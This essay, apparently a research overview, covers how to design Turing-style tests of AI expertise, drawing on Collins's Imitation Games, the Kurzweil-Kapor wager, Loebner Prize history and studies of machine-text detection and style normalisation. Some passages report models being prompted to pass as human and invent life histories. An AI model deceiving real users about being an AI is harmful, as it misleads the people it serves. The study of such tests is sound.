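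Opinions differ on whether an interviewer should have expert knowledge of how models fail. Temtsin and colleagues cite Turing's 1952 statement that the interviewer "should not be expert" about machines, and they therefore excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from the games against the machine.

The opposite view appears in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. A test is "long" if the AI communicates with the interviewers for at least two consecutive hours. It is "informed" if every interviewer and every human confederate has an expert understanding of contemporary AI and how it fails. It is "adversarial" if the interviewers do their best to identify the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human. When 175 people had made forecasts,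 their combined estimate for the first pass was May 2029.

These conditions are demanding, but the pass criterion is lenient. The AI passes if at least half the interviewers rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, it passes if at least half the interviewers pick one of the humans as the most likely impostor. Interviewers who guessed would pick a human five times in six. The AI could therefore pass even if half of them correctly picked it, which is three times the rate expected from guessing. With a single confederate, the same rule requires at least half the interviewers to rate the AI as more human than the confederate, which is the rate expected from guessing.

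The Metaculus conditions also don't require anyone to know a subject other than AI. An informed interviewer could spend two hours on nonsense words and attempted jailbreaks without asking about chemistry. This is sensible for testing whether a machine can pass as a person under determined scrutiny. It would get in the way of a test of chemical knowledge, because the interviewer could identify the model in the first minute even if it were the better chemist.

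A test can use both kinds of expertise by assigning them to different people. The chemist conducts the interview, asking only about chemistry, and says which party is the machine. Someone who knows language models well but no chemistry then reads the transcript and answers the same question. If these readers succeed well above chance over many interviews, the answers still contain clues to which party is the machine, despite the style guide, and the chemists may have relied on them too. If only the chemists succeed, they are probably detecting a difference in the chemistry.

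### Interviewers who know the subject

The most direct comparison of people with different amounts of subject knowledge is dated, because it used GPT-3. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question, without selecting the best, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

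The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The experimenters had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to pick out the answer of an "actual human philosopher", scored close to chance.

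So some knowledge of philosophy helped a great deal, but specialised knowledge of Dennett added little. But the blog readers who volunteered may be unusually well read, and many have presumably read Dennett. Unlike in an interview, nobody could ask a follow-up question. More importantly, an expert could find Dennett's answer by recognising his opinions or turns of phrase. An excellent philosophical answer that was unlike Dennett would count as a failure for the model. The 51% therefore measures how well GPT-3 imitated Dennett rather than how well it reasoned.

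Collins's tests with gravitational-wave physicists show more clearly how close to the subject an interviewer has to be. In 2015, physicists and social scientists answered the same questions. Specialist markers put the physicists 10 points ahead, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the field put them 7 points ahead. Other markers could not tell the groups apart.

Collins later gave the answers to two physicists from outside the field, one in theoretical optics and the other in particle physics. One put the gravitational-wave physicists 7 points ahead of the social scientists, while the other gave both groups 19. A doctorate in physics evidently does not guarantee that someone can recognise expertise in another branch of physics, although two markers are far too few to estimate how often it is enough.

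The more discerning of these two physicists was also the only marker to score Collins far below the real specialists, giving him 19 points and them 25. The specialists themselves had put him only 2 points behind. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether the marker had reacted to style. If so, an outsider singled out the non-physicist when the people who understood the answers did not, the same difference as between the software engineer and the chemist.

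Knowledge of a field also goes out of date. Collins marked the answers himself and thought that the physicists had misunderstood why a detector might be built underground. He had learned that the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air, but over the previous decade physicists had concluded that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He was marking correct answers as wrong because he had been away from the field. An interviewer with outdated knowledge could penalise a model, or a confederate, for being better informed.

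These results support choosing interviewers who are active in the confederate's own subfield over those who are eminent in the wider discipline. A polymer chemist may be little better than an educated outsider at judging an answer about enzyme mechanisms.

### Talking like a specialist and doing the work

Collins designed his tests, called Imitation Games, to detect what he calls interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares it to fluency in a language. People acquire it through long conversation with specialists. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work, which in gravitational-wave physics means performing calculations, building apparatus and contributing to papers. Collins had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics but not contributory expertise.

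In another of Collins's games, blind people pretend to be sighted and answer questions from sighted interviewers, alongside players who really can see. In the reverse game, sighted people pretend to be blind. The blind are much better at pretending, and Collins thinks this is because they have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing. Few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people talk about blindness. Skill at the game therefore depends on how much a player has heard the other group talk.

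A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of specialists' writing, so a model that passes an interview might be in the position of a blind player. An interviewer who asks only for explanations cannot rule this out. The physicists who failed to spot Collins in his first game were competent and well informed, and they could take their time over his answers.

Collins argues that someone with such fluency can make reasonable technical judgements. He compares his position with that of a peer reviewer or the manager of a technical project, neither of whom needs to be able to build the apparatus. For some uses of a model, such as advising on a research plan, this kind of judgement may be most of what a customer wants. The comparison with Collins also understates models' abilities in one respect, since he could not do the calculations and current models can do many of them.

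The interviewer can find out which kind of expertise a party has by setting it a task. One of the 2015 questions asked what would happen to an interferometer's sensitivity, at different frequencies, if its laser were ten times as powerful. Anyone who has listened to enough physicists can reply that a stronger laser helps at high frequencies, where the random arrival of photons limits the measurement, and may hurt at low ones, where light pushes the mirrors around. A better test of contributory expertise would be to supply an unpublished noise measurement from a real detector and ask for the most likely fault and the calculation that supports it. The party could not answer well by repeating what it had picked up from conversation. A written interview cannot test manual skill, because a model could describe an excellent way to align a mirror without having touched one.

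Specialists also know which published results their field disbelieves, and they rarely write this down. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming that gravitational waves coincided with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around the field and found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. To an outsider the paper looked as if it could win a Nobel Prize, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a physics preprint server. An interviewer could therefore ask for a recent result that looks respectable but that nobody in the field believes. The question works only if the answer hasn't been published. Collins has now published the story of Weber's paper, so a model could have learned it from his account.

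### Asking questions or reading a transcript

Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which can show whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". This suggests that the person giving the verdict should also ask the questions. Rathi, Bergen and Jones tested this in *Judging the Judges* (2025). Undergraduates held 616 five-minute conversations, each with one hidden party, and gave verdicts. Another 50 people from the same population then read 50 transcripts each and gave their own verdicts.

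The live interviewers were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment by the same group had found a gap of 16 percentage points, but its interviewers and readers came from different populations. When Rathi and colleagues drew both from the same population, most of the gap disappeared.

However, the live interviewers showed little skill at telling machines from people. The hidden party was a machine in 395 of the 616 conversations, so an interviewer who answered "machine" every time would also have been right 64% of the time. Rathi and colleagues suggest that interviewers may not have known which questions to ask. If so, the experiment shows that people who ask poor questions judge no better than people who read the transcripts, and the result may not apply to a specialist who knows what to ask.

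The readers also saw the full live interviews, including replies to follow-up questions. The experiment therefore tests whether the person who gives the verdict must be the one who asked the questions, but it cannot show whether the questions need to adapt to the answers. In the first chemistry interview, the chemist asked for an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, damp glassware and a stray proton, only because X and Y had given them. A list of questions written the day before would not have included that request. To find out whether adapting matters, researchers would need to compare free interviews with fixed lists, using specialists in both, which Rathi and colleagues did not attempt.

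The result is still useful to organisers because specialists' time is expensive. One chemist could conduct the interview, and several others could later read the transcript and each give a verdict with reasons. Language models are a cheaper substitute for these readers, but so far an unconvincing one. GPT-4o was right on 49% of Rathi and colleagues' transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since made a benchmark for such judges from 557 of Jones and Bergen's games. Extra readers show whether a verdict depends on one person's hunch, but they cannot replace extra interviews. If the chemist asked easy questions or the confederate answered unusually poorly, the same transcript will mislead all of its readers.

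## Who should answer for the humans

A human confederate who answers poorly makes any model look good, even to a specialist. In an experiment published in 1972, psychiatrists read typed conversations with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that simulated one. They did no better than chance at picking out the program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a common explanation, which is that paranoid patients often ignore questions and change the subject. PARRY did the same because it could not follow a conversation, so its failures looked like the patients' symptoms.

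Any test by comparison depends on its standard. Shieber (2004) gives the example of checking whether something is a metre long by comparing it with an object already taken to be a metre long. Experts vary far more than metre rules do. Suppose independent graders would score a model's chemistry answers at 70 out of 100, a tired generalist's at 60 and a leading specialist's at 85. The same model answers would then beat the generalist's but lose to the specialist's.

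Jones and Bergen's experiments may provide a real example, since Llama with a persona passed for human much more often among Prolific participants than among undergraduates. Both the interviewers and the confederates differed between the groups, so the students may have been better interviewers, or they may have seemed more human to other students. To separate the two effects, organisers would have to keep the same interviewers and change only the confederates.

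### Average practitioners, leading specialists and panels

If the confederate is an average practitioner, organisers can claim that a model that matches them answers as well as the professional a customer would normally consult. This is probably the most useful claim for someone deciding whether to rely on the model. But an average practitioner is hard to find. Organisers could draw names at random from the members of a chemical society, but most would decline, and those who accepted might be keener or less busy than most members.

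A model's success against a leading specialist, such as one of the academicians in the Feigenbaum Test, supports a stronger claim about its ability. Failure is much less informative, since a model could be better than 95% of chemists and still lose. Eminent experts also don't always give the best answers, because a famous chemist may not have run a reaction for 20 years.

Leading specialists in a small field also tend to know each other, so an interviewer may recognise a colleague's opinions and identify the human without learning anything about the model. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, discarded 11 games because the interviewer personally knew the confederate. This is a minor problem with strangers from the internet, but it could spoil most interviews among the few dozen people who work on one kind of catalyst.

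Interviewing several confederates separately shows how much experts differ and where the model falls among them. If a model outscored all of ten randomly chosen chemists, organisers could be 95% confident that it would outscore at least 74% of the profession, because a model that beats 74% of chemists would win ten times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With three chemists, the figure falls to 37%. Both figures assume that the scores reliably show who is better, but scores from a single interview may not. If the confederates instead wrote their answers jointly, the model could lose to the team even if it were better than every member.

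### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

In 2002, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules they agreed on. A committee of three people, one for each side and one neutral, appoints three interviewers and three human confederates. Each interviewer exchanges text messages for two hours with each confederate and two hours with the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. Each confederate has to answer questions for six of those hours and, unlike the computer, will get tired.

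The confederates do not have to be experts in anything, but the interviewers must not know them personally or by reputation. The rules also require the confederates to be human as people understood the term in 2001, without genetic enhancement or help from machine intelligence, such as brain implants or "the use of an external computer." The confederates and the computer should respond in as human a way as possible, and each may invent a life history.

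At least two of the three interviewers must judge the computer to be human. Each interviewer also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two confederates.

A computer that is indistinguishable from a human can often fail these criteria. If interviewers cannot tell the computer from the confederates, each ranks the four at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer then meets the first criterion 84% of the time but both criteria only 56% of the time. A session consists of at least three such trials, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If one success in three is enough, the indistinguishable computer wins 92% of the time, but if it needs all three, it wins 18% of the time. The committee that writes the detailed rules could therefore decide the bet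 by setting the number of trials the computer must pass.

The bet was still undecided in April 2026, according to its page on the Long Bets website, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test, but Kurzweil declined to count the result, in a statement republished by Integral Options (2014). GPT-4.5's and GPT-5's successes in five-minute and fifteen-minute tests do not count either, because the rules require two-hour interviews in a session called under the terms of the bet. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a computer an 85% chance of passing in time for Kurzweil to win (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett, 2020).

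### Confederates mistaken for machines

The wager's ranking rule takes into account confederates who do not seem very human, and there have been many. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, began at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The organisers recruited that year's ten interviewers and the confederates through a newspaper advertisement. Each program or person had one topic, and the interviewers had to stick to it.

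Cynthia Clay, a writer, was one of the people who answered the advertisement. Seibel (1992), who spoke to her, reports in *Turing Test, Etc* that the organisers chose her as a confederate because she knew a great deal about Shakespeare. She warned the interviewers that naming *Macbeth* was bad luck and pointed out the hissing "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches. Two or three interviewers (accounts differ) decided that she was a computer. Shieber, a referee that day, quotes one of them as reasoning that no "human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

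Clay's interviewers were members of the public. A Shakespeare scholar would have known that people like her exist, which is a good reason to pair expert confederates with expert interviewers. This may not solve the problem completely, because a chemist who remembers the yields from a 1987 paper could look like a machine even to another chemist.

The mistakes about Clay also helped the programs. Equipment failures had reduced the number of confederates from four to two, and the organisers had told the interviewers to expect at least two humans. An interviewer who followed this instruction and called Clay a computer had to call at least one program human. In a test with one model and one confederate, the model wins whenever an interviewer takes the confederate for the machine, so the verdict alone cannot show whether the model was convincing or the confederate was odd.

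Interviewers in later contests also mistook humans for machines. In 2003, each of the two confederates got the lowest possible score, "definitely a machine", from two interviewers. In 2008, an interviewer asked an international student what his favourite film was, and the student asked the same question back. Shah and Warwick, in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, report that the interviewer classified him as a machine and gave him 60 out of 100 for conversation because he had "missed some questions". Years later, they showed another transcript from that contest to a professor, who thought a teenage girl in it was not human.

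The most complete failure was that of Kevin Warwick, a professor who helped to organise a series of these tests. He served as a confederate at Bletchley Park in 2012, and none of his six interviewers classified him as human. One of them evidently did not recognise his references to *The Good Life*, a British television comedy. Warwick and Shah print the conversation in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, and in it Warwick also claims to be "still very young". *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, which analyses transcripts from the same day, calls mistaking a human for a machine the confederate effect.

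The Loebner Prize never awarded its grand prize, which was reserved for a program that passed a full Turing test. The last contest, in 2019, had no human competitors, so it could rank the chatbots but not compare them with people.

### Sessions with two humans

Organisers can measure the confederate effect by sometimes putting a human behind each letter. Huma Shah introduced 24 such control pairs into the 2008 contest, along with pairs of machines, as she describes in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge University Press, 2016). Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* that half of the 180 tests at Bletchley Park in 2012 were controls. Thirty used pairs of humans, 30 used pairs of machines and 30 were conversations with a single human.

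If interviewers may answer that both parties are human, all-human sessions show how often they mistake a confederate for a machine, and the model should be compared with that rate. In the 2023 experiment with GPT-4, where each interviewer met one hidden party, interviewers judged the real humans to be human in only 63% of 260 games. With the best prompt, GPT-4 was judged human in 41% of its games. That is 22 points below the actual humans, but the gap would be 59 points if humans were assumed to always pass.

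If interviewers have to name one party as the machine, they will always be wrong when both parties are human, so the overall error rate in these sessions is useless. The sessions can still help identify an unusual confederate. Suppose the organisers pair two chemists, A and B, in 20 sessions, each with a different interviewer, and 15 interviewers name A. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 25, so something about A's answers probably strikes people as mechanical. The organisers should then be suspicious of any success the model has against A.

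All-human sessions also help us interpret quality verdicts. If graders often prefer one competent chemist's answers to another's by 10 points, a model that trails its confederate by 10 points is within the normal range for chemists.

Interviewers need to be told at the start that X and Y may be two humans, two models or one of each. A chemist who has been promised exactly one machine will look for one even when both respondents are her colleagues, and her errors will be poor evidence of how she judges in general. The warning makes her task harder, and the control sessions take expert time that could have gone into testing the model.

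### What to ask of the confederate

Organisers of past tests have given confederates quite different instructions. In the 2023 experiment, confederates had to convince the interviewer that they were human. At Bletchley Park, they only had to be themselves and avoid sounding like machines, which would have made the machines' task easier. As an example of what to avoid, Shah and colleagues gave them a real chatbot's reply: "I can't deal with that syntactic variant yet."

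A chemist who is trying to prove she is human has a reason to add jokes, complaints about her supervisor and typing errors. These take up room she could have used for chemistry, and most would break the style guide. If the test is about expertise, it is better to ask her to answer as she would for a colleague whose experiment depended on the answer. Interviewers may then mistake her for the model more often, but the organisers get a fair sample of her expertise.

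Instructions to hide personal information can make a human seem like a machine. The Bletchley Park organisers asked confederates not to reveal their identity. When an interviewer asked one confederate for a name, the reply was "I do not have a name". The confederate also could not recall going to school or working for a living. The interviewer concluded that this was a machine, which Warwick and Shah consider a defensible decision. An invented name would have avoided the problem.

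Confederates at Bletchley Park and at a larger test in 2014 received no payment or other incentive. Some people don't need one. Clay told Seibel that she wasn't worried about whether anyone thought she was human, and saw the contest as a chance to talk about Shakespeare for three hours. But she named a different favourite play each time to keep herself interested, which confused the onlookers. An expert who finds the questions dull may put in less effort, which will make the model look better by comparison. Organisers could pay a fee plus a bonus for answers that independent graders find correct, rather than for being taken for human, which would bring back the jokes and typing errors.

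Time limits affect people far more than models. At the 1991 Loebner Prize contest, technical delays and the press's deadlines cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about 7. A chemist who types 40 words a minute needs almost four minutes to type a 150-word answer, not counting time to think. If she has five minutes per question, the test compares the model with her hurried work. If she has a day, she can sleep on the problem and check her arithmetic, so a model that still matches her has done something more impressive. Either limit is acceptable, but the organisers have to report it with the result, because a model that matches chemists at five minutes per question may not match them when they have a day.

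### Search, reference works and AI help

The wager's ban on external computers made more sense in 2002, when its main purpose was to keep out future humans who were part machine. Taken literally, it would stop a chemist from searching the literature, a normal part of her job. A model has been trained on much of that literature, so taking away her databases makes the comparison harder for her than her ordinary work. What a draw would show depends on which tools each side may use.

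| Confederate may use | Model may use | What a draw would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The model recalls and reasons as well as the expert does unaided |
| Search and databases | Search and databases | The model is as good an adviser as the expert under working conditions |
| Search and databases | Nothing | The unaided model matches an expert under working conditions |
| Search, databases and an AI model | Search and databases | The expert adds nothing measurable to what a model can do |

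The second combination suits most practical questions. The fourth is also worth testing, because many experts now work with AI and an employer may want to know whether the expert still improves the answer. But testing it gives little information about how the model compares with an expert working without AI.

Secret AI use is the most serious threat to the other three, because it makes the model look better than it is. If a confederate copies answers from a chatbot, the interviewer is comparing one model with another. Suppose interviewers identify the model 80% of the time against honest confederates and 50% of the time against those who copy. If a third of the confederates copy, the overall rate drops to 70%, and the model seems more convincing.

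In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen prevented participants from pasting text, but an expert at home can still read an answer from her phone and retype it. A supervised room with a locked-down computer is much safer. If the expert may search the web, the organisers also need to block AI summaries in the search results and record the pages she opens.

### Questions about identity

The interviewer can ruin the test by asking "Are you an AI?", because developers generally train their models to answer this truthfully. The organisers must therefore either instruct the model to pretend to be human or forbid the question.

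Tests of this kind have traditionally allowed pretence. Kapor's case for winning the bet, in KurzweilAI's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), depends on it. He argued that people learn mostly through experience, that much of this knowledge never gets into books, and that a smart interviewer would expose a machine by asking about life in a body. The wager's rules let the computer make up a childhood in reply. They also let the human confederates lie, which partly answers an old complaint that the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. Lying does not always hurt a human's chances. At Bletchley Park, a confederate claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, and the interviewer still correctly chose "human".

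A prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 play a teenager, and ChatGPT 5.2 kept up its part for as long as 100 minutes in the Finnish games. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a prediction-market question about a demanding Turing test, argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose on a technicality. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, though two hours with determined interviewers would be harder, and a developer may train later models to refuse.

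Having the model pretend to be human has a worse defect in a test of expertise, even when the pretence works, because the chemist ends up testing the model's acting. She might ask how often X has run a Grignard reaction, and X would have to invent years of lab experience. If the story is unconvincing, X loses for reasons unrelated to its chemistry, and if it is convincing, she may trust X's advice more because of experience it doesn't have.

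The alternative is to forbid questions about identity and biography. The Loebner Prize shows the danger of restricting interviewers. Its 1991 rules banned "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked the winning programmer how he would have unmasked his own program, both methods the programmer suggested broke that rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, had warned that limits on questioning often lead people to drastically overestimate computer systems.

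That warning applies fully to a test of whether a machine can pass as a person. It applies less to a test of chemistry, provided that the ban covers only the parties' identities and the interviewer can still set any chemical problem, including a trick question. Questions about practical experience, which Kapor was right to think revealing, are harder to judge. The organisers can rule out "Have you ever done this?" as a question about biography but allow "What would I see in the flask if the reagent had gone off?", which tests chemistry and which someone who has worked at the bench may answer better. They can also require both parties to answer without mentioning their own past.

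A referee would have to enforce the rule, as referees did for the Loebner Prize in 1991. If a forbidden question gets past the referee, both parties can reply with the same fixed sentence, such as "I can't answer questions about myself". That way the model never has to claim to be human, and the confederate doesn't have to improvise an evasion that makes her sound like a machine.

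## Matching writing style without changing content

When the model and the human expert both use the same fixed sentence, its wording doesn't reveal who sent it. In every other answer, the organisers want the two to sound alike without changing what either would have said, so they have to decide which differences to remove.

### Three kinds of tell

Surface tells, such as bold type, length and typing errors, have no bearing on an answer's quality. The same is true of timing tells, such as a 150-word reply that arrives after two seconds. Content tells can also reveal an answer's source, but most of them do bear on quality.

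| Kind of tell | Suggests the model | Suggests the human | What organisers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Headings, bold type, a closing offer of help | Typing errors, private abbreviations | Remove it |
| Timing | Long answers within seconds | Longer pauses before harder questions | Remove it |
| Content | Equal ease in every subfield, an invented reference | A forgotten temperature, deep knowledge of one niche | Leave it |

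If the chemist moves from Grignard reagents to enzyme kinetics and then to crystallography, the confederate slows down and admits that she is guessing, while the model answers everything with the same ease. Organisers could hide this difference by telling the model to feign ignorance outside one subfield, but they would then be testing a less capable model than the one customers can use. Conversely, if a rewriting program corrects a reference that the model invented, the model gets credit for accuracy it doesn't have.

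Some hedging is only style, but some is content. "It is worth noting that" is padding, but the chemist needs "probably" to judge how far to trust the advice. A model that writes "probably" in every sentence gives her less information than a colleague who uses it only for real doubts. As a rough test, a change affects only style if a copy editor who knows no chemistry could make it without consulting the writer.

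### How much of a model's voice survives

Many surface features besides layout can reveal that a language model wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro had written the other half under the same titles. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did about as well as chance. The majority vote of five who often used them for work such as editing and copywriting was wrong about only one article.

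Those five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. Paraphrasing the articles had almost no effect on their accuracy. Russell and colleagues then compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. One reader, who had already struggled with o1-pro, now missed every machine-written article, but the majority vote was right on all 60.

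In Jones and Bergen's chat games, by contrast, people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them. Russell's readers examined whole articles and were familiar with machine prose from working on it. A single 150-word answer offers less evidence than an article, but the answers in an hour's interview add up to the length of a long one. Readers like Russell's would be well suited to checking the chemist's transcripts for leftover clues.

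Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well style rules and rewriting hide which model wrote an answer. They trained a program to recognise which of four small models had written an answer, and it was right 96.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Limiting answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words reduced this only to 93.0%, and requiring plain text reduced it to 91.4%. With five commercial chatbots, the program scored 97.8% on the original answers and 91.4% after another model had paraphrased them. Only summarising lowered accuracy by a large amount, to 58.1%, which is still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

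The program had learned from 10,000 answers by each model, far more than any interviewer will have studied, and it compared models from 2024 with each other, not with people. The pattern is still a problem for organisers, because the only rewrite that hid the writer well also removed much of the answer.

### A style guide for both parties

A style guide is the safest way to match wording, because the writers apply it themselves and can see whether their meaning survives. A guide for the chemistry interview might have these rules:

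1. Write one paragraph of 50 to 150 words.
2. Use plain text, without bold type, headings, lists or emoji.
3. Begin with the answer. Do not greet the interviewer or comment on the question.
4. Use British spelling, and do not use contractions, dashes or exclamation marks.
5. Give the full name of a chemical the first time you mention it.
6. Say so when you are unsure or do not know.
7. Do not mention your own past.
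8. Stop when you have answered. Do not summarise or offer more help.

Suppose the chemist asks how to check whether an old bottle of Grignard reagent is still good. Without the guide, the model might write:

> Great question! There are two main options:
>
> - **Menthol titration (recommended):** Titrate a small sample with menthol, using 1,10-phenanthroline as the indicator — the color vanishes once the active reagent is used up. It's probably accurate to about 5%.
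> - **Acid titration:** This is quicker, but it's worth noting that it can read too high, because it also counts hydroxide from reagent that has already reacted with water.
>
> Let me know if you'd like a full procedure!

With the guide, it might write:

> I would titrate a small sample with menthol, using 1,10-phenanthroline as the indicator. The colour vanishes once the active reagent is used up. The result is probably accurate to about 5%. Titrating with acid is quicker but can give too high a result, because the acid also neutralises hydroxide from reagent that has already reacted with water.

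The rewrite removes the greeting, list, bold type, dash, American spelling and offer of help. It keeps both methods, the preference for menthol and the reason for it, the estimate of accuracy, and the word "probably".

The confederate has different habits to suppress. Her first draft might read "menthol + phen, acid reads high bc of hydroxide". Another chemist would understand this, but it is obviously human. She has to expand it, which takes time. A spellchecker and an automatic word counter would help.

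Software can also standardise the typography of the model's and the expert's answers. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), one fixed set of rules changed 46.2% of machine-written abstracts but only 17.1% of human ones, because publishers had already converted the human texts to plain characters. Such software applies the same rules to both sets of answers and cannot improve the chemistry in them, but organisers should check that it doesn't corrupt minus signs and superscripts.

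### Delayed delivery

Response speed needs separate treatment from writing style. Delays based on message length, like those in Jones and Bergen's games, account for typing time but not thinking time, because a person pauses longer over a hard question than an easy one, even when the answers are the same length.

Releasing both answers together once the slower party has finished avoids this problem, because the interviewer can't tell which party took longer. A time limit is still necessary, and the confederate should get a warning shortly before it, because an answer that stops mid-sentence would identify her.

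Delaying the model's replies doesn't alter their wording, so there is no risk of changing the content. But it hides a real advantage of the model, since customers may care a great deal about getting a reply in seconds. Organisers can report response times alongside the verdicts.

### Rewriting by a separate model

Style normalisation can remove habits that writers do not notice in their own prose. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), researchers and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote research proposals under the same headings, and a language model then edited all the proposals to match one style. In a small check, expert judges distinguished the machine's proposals from the human ones with 50% accuracy, which is chance. Si compared every edited human proposal with its original by hand to make sure nothing had been lost.

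Their instructions to the editing model show how easily an edit for style can change content. They forbade any change to the ideas and any renaming of models, but they also told the editor to replace every version of Claude with Claude 3.5 and every version of LLaMA with LLaMA-3. A proposal that relies on an outdated model reveals that its writer is behind the field, so these replacements removed a clue that came from the proposal's content rather than its style.

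Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice only partly works. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three models' rewrites had longer words, a more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions and less use of "I" than the originals. Telling the models to keep the author's voice and emotional tone reduced these changes by 32% but did not reverse them.

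The rewrites also contained fewer causal connectives (words like "because") and more abstract summary. Losing a "because" would matter more in a technical answer than in a story, since in a technical answer it introduces the reasoning that the interviewer wants to judge. Automatic comparisons of meaning may not catch the loss. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity to their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the changes were mainly stylistic.

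Most of the damage would probably be to the confederate's answers. A model's answer is presumably already close to the register these models tend to write in, so a normaliser has less to change in it.

### Game-theory problems by professors and GPT-5

In *Human or Machine?* (February 2026), Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi used a more drastic normaliser. They tested whether people who had studied game theory could tell exam problems written by professors from problems written by GPT-5. The professors' problems came from advanced undergraduate courses at Berkeley, Columbia, Harvard, Penn and Yale. GPT-5 wrote one set from a short prompt and another from a 277-line prompt, which warned it that an expert evaluator would try to identify its work. The experiment used 90 problems from each of the three sources.

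Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrote every problem in two stages. It first reduced the problem to a short summary of its game-theoretic content, then used the summary to write a new problem that the original solution still had to solve. This resembles the summarising that best hid the identities of Sun's models, but here the original solution limits how much the mathematics can change. Gemini also wrote all the solutions that evaluators saw, including those to the professors' problems, so the style of a solution could not reveal who had set the problem.

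The 67 evaluators were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. Each classified 40 problems as written by a human or a machine, rated their confidence and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. One group saw long-prompt problems with solutions, another saw them without solutions, and the third saw short-prompt problems with solutions.

On average, evaluators were right 50.9% of the time. Individual scores ranged from 30% to 70%, about the range 67 people would produce by guessing. Doctoral students did no better than undergraduates, and people who expected to do well did not. Evaluators called 57% of the professors' problems and 55% of GPT-5's problems human.

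With this many answers, an average ability above about 53% is unlikely for people working in these conditions. But the conditions were not demanding, and many evaluators who had the solutions must have skimmed them. The median classification took 30 seconds, while a professor's problem and its solution together ran to about 440 words plus equations, which would take most people nearly two minutes to read. Every problem also went through the normaliser, so the experiment cannot show how much the rewriting contributed to the result. The evaluators read finished problems and could not ask the writer why, for example, a payoff was 3 and not 2, so the result is weak evidence about what a specialist could discover with follow-up questions.

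### The pooled randomisation test

Combining all the evaluators' answers might reveal a difference too faint for any one of them to detect. Golub and colleagues looked for such a difference with a randomisation test, which compares the answers' accuracy under the true labels with their accuracy under shuffled labels.

Suppose three evaluators each classify the same four problems. Professors wrote problems 1 and 2, and GPT-5 wrote 3 and 4. All three evaluators call problem 1 human, two call problem 2 human, one calls problem 3 human and one calls problem 4 human. They have given 9 correct answers out of 12. Now keep their answers as they are, but pretend that a different pair of problems was the human pair. There are six possible pairs:

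| Problems labelled human | Correct answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the truth) | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 |

If there were no difference between the sources, the true labels would be one of six equally likely sets and would give the highest accuracy one time in six. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or 0.17, which is weak evidence. Four problems can never give a smaller p-value, but with 20 problems there are 184,756 possible labellings. Golub and colleagues drew 10,000 labellings at random and counted how many gave an accuracy at least as high as the true one. The method also allows for a problem that misleads everybody in the same way, because changing that problem's label makes all the answers to it right or wrong together.

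Golub and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for all 2,680 classifications. Accuracy was 51.2% in the two groups that saw solutions (p = 0.002) and 53.4% for the 920 classifications those groups made with medium or high confidence (p = 0.0006). They conclude that GPT-5's problems differ from the professors' in what the problems require of a solver, not in how they read.

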